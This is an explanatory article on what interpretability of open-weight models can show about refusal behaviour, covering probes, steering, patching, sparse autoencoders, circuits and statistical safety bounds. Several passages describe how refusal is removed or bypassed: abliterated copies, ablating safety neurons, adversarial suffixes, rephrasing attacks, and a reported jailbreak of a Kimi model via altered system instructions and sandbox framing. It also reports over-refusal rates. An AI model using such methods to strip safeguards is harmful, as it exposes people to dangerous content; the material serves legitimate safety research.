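# Interpretability of open-weight models as a safety tool: what analysing released models can and cannot establish about deployed behaviour

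## Released models, internal analysis and claims about deployed behaviour

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough hardware can download such a model, run it, alter it and record every number it computes. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on their developers' machines, and outsiders exchange text with them through a website or a programming interface.

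Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its outputs. It is appealing for safety because ordinary tests cover only a finite set of inputs. Two models can give identical answers on a test but compute them differently, one by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. Examining their internals could in principle tell the two apart. The assumption that this makes systems safer is largely untested, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A researcher who analyses downloaded weights learns about those weights on the inputs she ran, but safety questions usually concern what a product will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

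### What a release contains

Definitions of "open-weight" differ slightly. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) require the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) applies the term to any release whose parameters people can download or run locally, with no conditions on training data, training code, filtering procedures or licence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the training code and datasets. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come with code for running them but not for training them.

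A few developers release far more. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM come with training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a release in which the weights and the training and evaluation code carry an Apache 2.0 licence and every training dataset is public, though downloaders must first accept a use policy. A researcher can find out which components produce a refusal from the weights alone, but finding out which training examples caused it requires the data and often the checkpoints too. Michaelov and colleagues therefore rate open weights as only "sometimes" sufficient for mechanistic work.

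A release usually leaves out the service as well. A deployed system consists of the weights and everything else that shapes behaviour in use: the system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's message), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, the rule for picking each next word from the model's probabilities, the numerical precision of the arithmetic, and any later training. Michaelov and colleagues argue that nobody outside the provider can tell which of these parts produced a given behaviour in a closed product. They also cite evidence that behaviour can differ between versions, since the parts change over time. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had scores that differed by as much as 60% between versions of the same model.

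Open weights complicate claims about deployed behaviour because the same weights can run in many systems at once, including the developer's own app, another company's hosting service and somebody's laptop. On the laptop, the provider's monitoring and filters are absent. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos makes this point by comparing an open-weight model to a helper that you take home and use as you like.

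### Models and tools in use in late 2026

Almost every method of mechanistic interpretability requires recording or changing a model's internal states while it runs. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose provider supplies these states. Developers can study their own systems, and Anthropic researchers have published internal analyses of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outsiders cannot repeat that work on the same model, so they study models whose weights have been released. Researchers without the necessary hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or its European counterpart. Both give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models and provide a software library, NNsight, for manipulating them.

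Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, hosts much of the shared tooling. In November 2026 its models included Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, as well as old and very small research models such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. Newcomers no longer have to build their own tools first. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 and Alibaba's Qwen Scope supply ready-made sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal numbers as a few readable features. Circuit Tracer draws a graph of the steps behind a single output. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, and Natural Language Autoencoders turn such a state into prose. Users can also search more than 50 million features and directions, or change a model's behaviour from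 a web page.

Among the models on the platform whose names state a size, only Llama 3.3 exceeds 32 billion parameters. The platform does not list Kimi K3, an open-weight model that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, describes as close to the best closed models. People also disagree about whether open release helps safety on balance. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a public letter that open models increase transparency and let people find and repair vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

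### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which mainly carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. Neither overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so the list works as a running sum, and researchers call this sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ it equals

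h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ is the token's starting list, or embedding. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step between layers.) The numbers that a network computes in this way for a particular input are its activations.

Suppose a model has one layer and a residual stream of two numbers at each position, where real models have thousands. At the last token of "How do I make a bomb?", the stream starts at (1, 0). An attention head that responds to the word "bomb" adds (0, 4). The MLP then adds half of the second number to the first, a contribution of (2, 0), so the stream ends at (3, 4). For "How do I make a cake?", the head and the MLP add nothing, and the stream stays at (1, 0). The output stage uses only the first number and refuses whenever it exceeds 2.

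Nobody starts with such a description of a real network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of working towards one. Researchers can start with a human concept, such as harmfulness, and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Or they can reverse-engineer the network by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Probes and steering are usually used to look for known concepts, while sparse autoencoders and circuits belong to reverse engineering.

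### What each method can show

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. If she ran many harmful and harmless requests through the toy model, she would find that the second number ends at 4 for the bomb-like requests and 0 for the cake-like ones. A probe that labels a request harmful whenever this number exceeds 2 would be right every time. But the output stage doesn't use the number, which is left over from an earlier step, so at that point it correlates with harmfulness without playing a causal role. As a standard precaution, researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. This exposes probes flexible enough to fit anything, but a probe that passes is still only evidence of a correlation.

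To identify causes, the researcher has to change the activation. Setting the second number to zero erases what the probe reads and turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), but the toy model still refuses. If she erases the first number instead, the activation becomes (0, 4) and the model complies. Barez and colleagues caution that in real networks, behaviour that survives an erasure does not prove that the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

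Steering adds a direction to the activations, usually the average activation on one kind of input minus the average on another. With one request of each kind, the toy model gives (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). Adding this vector to the cake request produces (3, 4), and the model refuses to discuss cake. Subtracting it from the bomb request produces (1, 0), and the model complies. Adding only half the vector moves the cake request to (2, 2), which does not exceed the threshold, so the model does not refuse. Steering gives causal evidence about the whole vector, but most of this vector's length lies in the second number, which the output stage ignores. A direction can therefore reliably change behaviour without accurately describing what the model normally computes.

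Activation patching is more exact about location. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the replacement),

where M is some score of the behaviour. Let M be the first number minus 2, so that a positive score means refusal. The bomb request scores 1. Replacing its final first number with the one from the cake run gives (1, 4), a score of −1 and an effect of 2. Replacing the final second number gives (3, 0) and no effect at all. But if the researcher patches the attention head's output, before the MLP has used it, the MLP has nothing to pass on, the stream ends at (1, 0), and the effect is again 2. The same quantity matters at one point in the computation and not at the next. A patching result is therefore causal for a given place, a given pair of inputs and a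 given score, and it can change if the researcher substitutes zeros or averages for the values from the second run.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, that nobody knows in advance what the parts are. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features. If it has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) for the toy model, it can rebuild (3, 4) exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The penalty favours the third direction alone because the total strength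 is 5 rather than 7.

The researcher then looks at the texts on which that feature is strong, sees requests about weapons and labels it "weapons". At this point she has only a correlation. When she subtracts the feature, leaving (0, 0), the model complies, so she has causal evidence too. But the "weapons" feature still blends the number that drives refusal with the number that does nothing, because the training objective favours economical descriptions and does not depend on how later steps use the activation. Barez and colleagues note that many features extracted from large models may have no causal role.

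A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a behaviour together. Here it runs from the attention head to the MLP to the output stage. Researchers find circuits by patching the connections between components and discarding those that make little difference, or by estimating all the effects at once from gradients, which is much faster but less exact. Circuit Tracer first builds a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates part of the original, and draws its graph from that model. A circuit diagram is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original model. Researchers can remove the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears. They can also keep the circuit, overwrite everything outside it with activations from a different input, and check that the behaviour remains. A circuit that passes both tests is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour on the tested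 inputs.

### Five claims about refusal

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and refusal is a convenient example because it is easy to observe and matters to safety. Someone who has run these experiments on a released model might then make any of the following claims.

1. This component affects refusal on these prompts.
2. This is how the model refuses.
3. The model will refuse on all inputs of a stated kind.
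4. The served system will refuse.
5. Other models refuse in the same way.

Each claim goes further beyond the experiment than the one before, but a later claim can be true even when an earlier one is false. For example, a deployed system may refuse a request because of a filter when the model inside it would have complied, and two models may share a mechanism that protects neither of them.

A well-controlled intervention is enough to support the claim about a component. The researcher intervenes on the component by patching, erasing or steering, and measures the change in refusals on a named set of prompts. Repeating this with random directions or unrelated components tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines of this kind among the common faults of the literature.

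To explain how the model refuses, she needs to account for the whole behaviour, which means testing necessity and sufficiency, checking that the intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged, and estimating how much remains unexplained. The unexplained part is often large. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Backup components make the unexplained part hard to detect. If the toy model had a second head that added (0, 4) only when the first head failed to, patching the first would show no effect, even though the first head adds (0, 4) in every normal run. Researchers have found single directions that switch refusal on and off in open models, but according to the survey, such a direction may not be the only representation of refusal or a complete one.

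A correct explanation of a mechanism may not guarantee how the model behaves on every input. The toy model's head responds to the word "bomb". If the same request is written in another language and the head adds nothing, the stream stays at (1, 0) and the model complies. The explanation is still correct, but the mechanism does not cover those inputs. A claim about all inputs of some kind therefore needs a definition of that kind precise enough to check, evidence that all such inputs meet the conditions that trigger the mechanism, and a thorough search for exceptions or, better, a proof that there are none. Sharkey and colleagues count the ability to predict a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" as part of understanding it. Current circuit methods mostly explain why a model chooses one token on a given prompt, whereas a harmful answer runs to hundreds of tokens.

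Claims about a served system also need evidence about everything around the weights. Suppose a provider's system prompt shifts the first number by −2. The bomb request now ends at (1, 4) and the toy model complies, even though its weights are exactly those the researcher analysed. Something similar may have happened to Kimi 2.6, another Moonshot model. Mindgard, an AI security company, told CBS News that it had obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons after interfering with the model's system instructions and presenting the session as a sandbox, a secure test environment. This is Mindgard's own account, and Moonshot had not responded to it. The weights may also differ from the original release. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for copies whose refusals have been removed. To support a claim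 about a served system, researchers have to establish which weights are running and at what precision, then test refusals through the service, with its prompt, filters and tools in place, and repeat the tests after each update.

Extending the finding to other models requires saying what "the same way" means. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which different models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also match. Recurring patterns across models give the weak form some support, but the evidence for the strong form rests largely on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile. Two models can share an algorithm and still need different steering vectors. If the toy model's two numbers are rotated by a quarter turn, the bomb request gives (4, −3), the cake request gives (0, −1), and the output stage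 refuses when the second number falls below −2. The algorithm is the same, but adding the original steering vector, (2, 4), to the cake request now gives (2, 3), which does not trigger a refusal. The vector that works here is (4, −2). To claim a shared mechanism, a researcher therefore has to find the corresponding components in each model and repeat the interventions there. Outsiders cannot do that with a closed model, so they have to study an open surrogate and use the closed model's text outputs to argue that the two are alike.

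## Finding the mechanism behind a refusal

A refusal involves at least two steps: the model has to detect that a request is harmful, and it has to produce words that decline it. A researcher first has to decide which of these she is trying to explain. The toy model represented the steps separately, with harmfulness in the second number and refusal in the first.

Language models seem to represent whether an instruction is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The two groupings did not always correlate strongly. In a task designed to invert the model's replies, steering along the harmfulness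 direction and steering along the refusal direction had opposite effects, which is causal evidence that the two representations are distinct.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a split across layers between recognising harm and refusing in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In the middle layers, the harm direction for English had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the harm directions for several Indian languages (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was largest in the late layers, and its similarity to the harm direction never exceeded 0.10. A model can therefore recognise harm and still comply, and a study of "the safety mechanism" that doesn't distinguish recognition from refusal may explain the wrong one.

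### What a refusal score measures

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on one direction. The study scored each answer for refusal by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and for safety by using Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content.

Measures of refusal and harmfulness can give conflicting results for the same answer. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 159 harmful prompts before giving it any safety training. The model refused 55.35% of them and gave harmful answers to 48.43%. These figures total more than 100%, so at least six answers counted as both. The refusal classifier read only the first 150 characters, so it would count an answer that declines and then helps as a refusal.

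A low harm score can also come from incompetence. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that had counted as non-harmful, all from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. The same models gave harmful answers less often in four lower-resource languages than in English (52.7% against 64.3%), but they did not refuse more often, so looking for a refusal mechanism would not explain the drop.

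### Testing an explanation step by step

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) worked through most of the steps needed to explain refusal in six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Llama 2, Mistral, Guanaco, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They describe refusal as a three-stage process. First, attention heads called detection heads respond to harmful words in the request. Next, safety neurons, single units inside the MLPs, pass on and strengthen the signal. Finally, refusal heads produce the refusal while the model generates its answer.

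The work starts with prompts that differ in harmfulness and in as little else as possible. If all the harmful prompts concern weapons and all the harmless ones concern cooking, any component that responds to the topic will look like a harm detector. Chu and colleagues used 51 pairs of prompts that were equal in length and differed by a single word, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a model. These pairs rule out differences in length and phrasing, but they make the analysis more likely to pick out components that respond to particular words, and harmful intent doesn't always depend on a single word.

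Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, help test whether the detection heads respond only to alarming vocabulary. In the three models tested, these heads gave between a quarter and a third of the signal they gave on harmful prompts, so they respond to more than vocabulary. In Llama 2, the refusal heads' signal was no stronger on these prompts (0.145) than on ordinary harmless ones (0.148), yet the model refused 69.4% of a large sample of such prompts, by a count of refusal phrases. The proposed circuit, at least as measured at the end of the prompt, therefore doesn't seem to explain Llama 2's needless refusals.

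Next, the researcher has to narrow thousands of components down to a few candidates. To find detection heads, Chu and colleagues calculated for each attention head

D = average over all pairs of (A_harmful − A_harmless),

where A is the attention from the final token of the prompt to the word that differs. A head with a large positive D looks at "bomb" much more than it looks at "model". For the other two groups they took the average activation while the model wrote a refusal, subtracted the average while it wrote a helpful answer to the harmless twin, and measured how much each head or neuron added along the resulting direction.

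Scores like these take little compute, but they are correlations, and a refusal differs from a set of instructions in tone and format as well as in the decision behind it. Probes have a similar weakness. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a probe sorted harmful prompts into ten categories with a score of 0.937, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.497, so the first result was not due to chance. But a probe on the first block of the network scored 0.903, so probe accuracy is weak evidence of where the model recognises harm.

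To test whether the candidates matter, Chu and colleagues removed growing numbers of detection heads or safety neurons and measured how much the refusal heads still contributed. The contribution fell sharply. To rule out general damage to the network as the cause, they also removed the same number of randomly chosen components, averaging over ten draws, and the contribution hardly fell.

Removal can also put a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Activation patching mostly avoids this problem because the replacement values come from a real run. Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless prompts of a pair. In five models, replacing the harmful prompt's output with the harmless prompt's closed 19.5–34.6% of the gap in refusal-head activity between the two prompts, and the reverse swap closed 39.4–70.6%. In Llama 3 the figures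 were only 0.7% and 18.2%.

Chu and colleagues call their removal results "definitive causal proof" that detection heads and safety neurons drive refusal, but the patching results support a weaker claim. Five of the six models have a route from detection to refusal, but about two thirds or more of the gap remained in them when the detection heads carried no harmful signal, presumably because other components carry it too. In Llama 3, the route barely matters by this measure. These tests also measured activity inside the model rather than its answers. When Chu and colleagues measured answers, removing parts of the circuit lowered the rate of safe responses under attack in all six models, but they reported no random control for that test.

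They also ran the reverse test, strengthening the components. When they attacked the strengthened models with adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimised to overcome a refusal), the average rate of safe responses was 69.7%, compared with 43.2% for the original models. They had recalculated the suffixes for the strengthened models, so the gain was not only due to using outdated attacks. However, stronger settings often made the models less safe, so strengthening the circuit further does not reliably produce more refusal.

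An intervention may change refusals because it makes a model more cautious in general or damages it. Tests on harmless requests and ordinary tasks can help detect these effects. After the strengthening, five of the six models more often refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, while Llama 2's fell from 69.4% to 64.2%. Accuracy on four standard benchmarks reportedly dropped by 1.7% on average, but Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on a test of physical common sense. These tests are especially important here because the study's human annotator followed a rule that counted incoherent answers as safe, so a badly damaged model could have scored well.

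Finally, the explanation has to hold on prompts that weren't used to find it. Otherwise it may describe only the researcher's sample. Researchers can test it on new prompts of the same kind, on other datasets or against other forms of attack, and the results can differ. Strengthening the proposed mechanism in Qwen2.5 raised its rate of safe responses from 4% to 93% against an attack that evolves fluent prompts, but only from 4% to 20% against one in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request.

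Guanaco was also tested on a second dataset, made up of plain harmful requests. Strengthening all three groups of components raised the share of its answers containing stock refusal phrases from 39% to 82%, but lowered the share that Llama Guard classified as safe from 63% to 38%. Used alone, the two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the intervention worked. The list of refusal phrases includes "However" and "instead", which can also appear in helpful answers.

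### Where three studies locate refusal

Chu and colleagues compared activations within a model, whereas *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared weights between models. The study used two pairs of models with matching architectures, and only one model in each pair had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner, then read the hybrid's answers to count its refusals. They tested it on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so any refusal by the hybrid had to come from the copied weights.

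Transferring MLP weights produced far more refusals than transferring attention weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts when given all of RealSafe-R1-7B's MLP weights, and 8 when given all of RealSafe-R1-7B's attention weights. In the second pair, built on Llama-3.1-8B, MLP weights produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, and attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0. RealSafe-R1-7B refused all 100 harmful prompts, so, chance variation aside, at least 31 of its refusals depended on both kinds of weights together or on weights of neither kind. The hybrid with RealSafe-R1-7B's MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the hybrid with its attention weights.

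Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding at each step the block that produced the most refusals. The block covering layers 8 to 11 was chosen first in all six searches. This is weak evidence for a precise location, because the block by itself produced only 13 refusals out of 100 in the first pair and never more than 2 out of 30 in the second. In one search it was chosen first without producing any, because the rule for breaking ties counted other safe answers. The two pairs also differed in which half of the network produced more refusals. In the first pair, the later half produced 44 out of 100 and the earlier half 24. In the second pair, on one benchmark, the earlier half produced 18 out of 30 and the later half none.

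The blocks also interacted. In the first pair, six blocks together gave 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. A block's contribution therefore depends on which others are already present, so a ranking of blocks does not measure a fixed amount of refusal in each one.

Yu and colleagues asked what refusal mechanism exists before safety training. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, they gave every MLP neuron an on/off switch and adjusted the switches to find a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces refusals by itself while the remaining neurons produce none. The intact models refused between 15.63% and 48.04% of harmful prompts from a dataset not used in the search. The circuits alone, each less than 1% of its model, refused all of these prompts, and the models without them refused none.

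The authors conclude that weak refusal circuits are already present in models that have only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. An appendix shows that the Mistral model had been tuned to follow instructions, so only the other two models support the conclusion. The search used only harmful prompts, so a set of neurons that refuses everything would also have achieved the perfect score. The circuit refuses 100% of prompts when the whole model refuses 15.63%, so it does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Choosing among about a million switches is a kind of training, and it could have created the refusal behaviour rather than uncovered it. Running the same search for a behaviour the model lacks would help show which happened.

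Removing the circuit reduced refusals on a second benchmark to 0.63% or less in all three models. As a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons reduced refusals from 55% to 38% in Llama and from 61% to 23% in Qwen, but increased them from 36% to 42% in Mistral. Much of the effect in Qwen could therefore come from damage of any kind.

Restricting safety training to the circuit gives better evidence that the selected neurons matter. Yu and colleagues compared this with the same training restricted to an equal number of randomly chosen parameters. Over four runs, harmful prompts succeeded against Llama 5.48% of the time with circuit-only training and 20.28% with the random selection. The figures were 11.32% and 19.81% for Qwen, and 5.35% and 12.58% for Mistral. Llama's rate before any of this training was about 50%, so training the random selection achieved about two thirds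 of the improvement that circuit-only training did.

All three studies find that MLPs play a large role. In the experiments of Chu and colleagues, removing safety neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than removing detection heads did. The studies disagree about attention, largely because their methods differ. Copying weights can only reveal what safety training changed, so it would miss even important heads that already responded to harmful words before that training and barely changed during it. Yu and colleagues left attention intact and searched only the MLPs, so they could not have found a detection head. Chu and colleagues assumed from the start that attention heads handle detection, reasoning that a neuron works at one token position and cannot compare words.

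The studies also differ on whether a model has one circuit to find. Chu and colleagues repeated their analysis on random samples of 80% of their prompt pairs and recovered mostly the same safety neurons. The Jaccard overlap (the number of components two sets share divided by the number that appear in either) ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 across the six models. When Yu and colleagues ran independent searches on the same weights, the overlap was only 0.26. Two circuits of 10,000 neurons with that overlap share about 4,100, which is far more than chance but less than half of each.

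A fixed formula will give similar rankings when applied to samples that share most of their prompts. This similarity shows that the procedure is stable, but it doesn't show that only one set of neurons can produce the refusal. The 0.26 suggests that several sets can, so any single circuit may be incomplete.

Yu and colleagues also followed the circuit in Llama-3-8B through early safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78 over 20 checkpoints, and the overlap between the original circuit and those found several steps later was about 0.60. Starting from the previous circuit biases each search towards it, so fresh searches might have found less overlap. Either way, further training can make a circuit diagram out of date.

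### How training data shapes the mechanism

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) uses the wording of refusals in the training data to explain why refusal can reduce to a single direction. Developers train models to refuse by showing them harmful prompts paired with refusals, and many of those refusals begin with the same few words.

The argument starts at the model's last layer. Each token k in the vocabulary has its own vector w_k, and the model gives a token a higher probability when the final activation points more strongly along that token's vector. If the correct first token is r, one training example pushes the final activation in the direction

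w_r − (p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2 + …),

where p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The push goes towards the correct token and away from the average of what the model was predicting. If every refusal starts with "I", then every push contains the same w_r. Unless the second term varies a great deal, thousands of examples about bombs, fraud and poison all push in much the same direction.

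Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is close to 1 when a set of vectors lies mostly along one line and rises as they spread over more directions. For the opening tokens themselves, the stable rank is the number of examples divided by the number that share the most common opening. Eighty refusals that all begin with "I" have a stable rank of 1. If half begin with "I", it is 2, and if sixteen openings occur five times each, it is 16.

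The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute. Labunets took the activations on 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from each. The resulting vectors had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. He then measured how the activations moved after one small training step on the first token of a refusal, and these movements had a similarly low stable rank. Steps towards a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards random English words moved them the opposite way. The match was far from perfect, as the main axis of the training movements in a middle layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

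The evidence so far is correlational, because the model had already finished its training. Labunets therefore trained new refusals into it. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions, which the model would normally answer, with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. He trained a separate copy of the model on each version and compared the copies at the first checkpoint where they refused at least 60% of the questions. The questions were the same throughout, so the copies differed in how their refusals were worded. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and refusal depended less on any single direction.

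Labunets tested one small model, in English, on small sets of prompts. He estimated each direction on the same prompts he used to test it, so the results don't show that the directions would work on new ones. His calculations also cover only the first token of each refusal and only one form of training, in which the model imitates written examples. He considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

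Even so, the questions in the chemistry experiment were harmless, so the refusal direction that emerged had little to do with recognising danger. It reflected how the model had learned to begin a refusal. A single refusal direction found in a released model may therefore partly reflect how the people who wrote the training examples tended to phrase refusals. Two developers who start from identical weights could end up with different geometries because one of them varied the wording of its apologies. The 2024 result may apply so broadly partly because many developers' refusal data use similar phrasing, although none of these studies tested that.

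A researcher studying a model with public training data, such as OLMo, can count how often each opening appears in the refusals it was trained on. If only the weights are available, she has to rely on the openings of the model's own refusals, which are a poor guide to those in the training data. The responses in one dataset that Labunets used had far more varied openings than the refusals OLMo produced for the same prompts.

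## From an explanation to a guarantee

All of the refusal studies start from answers that somebody observed and work back to what produced them. Chu and colleagues could be right about every component on their prompts, and the next prompt could still get past the mechanism they describe. A guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has run. It names a set of inputs S and a standard for the answers, and it comes in a strong form,

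for every input x in S, the answer to x meets the standard,

or a weaker one,

for inputs drawn at random from a distribution D, the answer fails the standard with probability at most p.

The weaker form allows failures as long as they are rare under D. That may be enough for ordinary mistakes, but attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Testing can support the weaker form, but the strong form requires either running every input in S or reasoning from the weights. Running every input is infeasible for all but very short text, since a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. People therefore hope that interpretability can supply the reasoning, although Barez and colleagues warn that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".

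### What 3,000 refusals establish

Suppose a researcher draws 3,000 harmful prompts at random from a large collection, runs each one once, and gets 3,000 refusals. If the true failure rate on the collection is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so she can say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of the collection. A service that received a million such prompts a day could still give 1,000 harmful answers a day without contradicting her result. To get the bound down to one in a million, she would need about three million refusals in a row. She also needs a reliable way of scoring answers. If her classifier overlooks half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

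The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same collection. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a particular trick, and the model fails every time it meets that trick. A sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including such a prompt, so the test will nearly always miss the failure. An attacker who knows the trick will use it in every prompt and succeed every time. If the trick is too new to appear in the collection, drawing a larger sample will not reveal it.

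A researcher can use internal evidence to choose what to test. If refusal depends on attention heads that respond to harmful words, she should try harmful requests that avoid those words. Any failure she finds this way is useful. But if she finds none, she can't estimate the model's failure rate in deployment from that result, because she chose the prompts herself.

It could also reduce the number of inputs that need testing. Suppose she could prove that the model refuses every prompt containing a word from a fixed list, and that such prompts make up 90% of the collection. She could then run all 3,000 tests on the other 10%. If the model refused every time, the failure rate there would be at most 0.1%, and the rate over the whole collection would be at most 0.01%, a tenth of the earlier bound.

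This calculation needs a proof rather than a plausible explanation. If the explanation is wrong about 1% of the prompts it is supposed to cover, the model could be failing on 0.9% of the collection, and she wouldn't know because she has stopped testing those prompts. If she had spread her 3,000 prompts over the whole collection, she would have expected to see about 27 failures.

### Where explanations fall short of the computation

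Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how closely it rebuilds a model's activations, but even a tiny error can change the model's output. In the toy model of refusal, the output stage refuses when the first of two numbers exceeds 2. Suppose the stream ends at (2.1, 8), so the model refuses. If an autoencoder rebuilds this as (1.9, 8), it loses less than 0.1% of the activation, measured by squared length, but the output stage now complies. An autoencoder that rebuilds it as (2.1, 4) loses 23%, and the model still refuses. A better test is to put the rebuilt activation back into the model and check the output, although an average over many ordinary inputs can still hide a rare reversal.

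Replacement models raise the same difficulty one step later, because two networks can agree on the tested inputs but compute their answers differently. The toy model's MLP adds half of the second number to the first. A replacement could instead learn to add 2 to the first number whenever the second is positive. Both models would end at (3, 4) for the bomb request and (1, 0) for the cake request. But for a question about fireworks, the attention head adds only (0, 2), so the original ends at (2, 2) and complies, while the replacement ends at (3, 2) and refuses. Anyone relying on the replacement would wrongly predict that the original refuses.

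In practice, the replacement model often disagrees with the original, even on ordinary text. When Ameisen and colleagues introduced circuit tracing at Anthropic in 2025, their best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To draw a graph for a prompt, they measured the difference between the two models on that prompt and added it back as error terms. The graph then reproduces the output exactly, but the error terms have no interpretation, and on some prompts they account for much of the output. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year, reported that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures coverage, the share of a model's behaviour that an analysis has examined, which few interpretability papers report.

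A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being complete. If the toy model had a second attention head that responded to "explosive" just as the first responds to "bomb", a researcher whose prompts all mentioned bombs would find the first head, show that it was necessary and sufficient on her prompts, and miss the second. For refusal, this would mean only that the model was safer than she thought. If the behaviour were a harmful one that she wanted to remove, she would delete the first head, see the behaviour disappear from her tests, and release a model that could still produce it through the second head.

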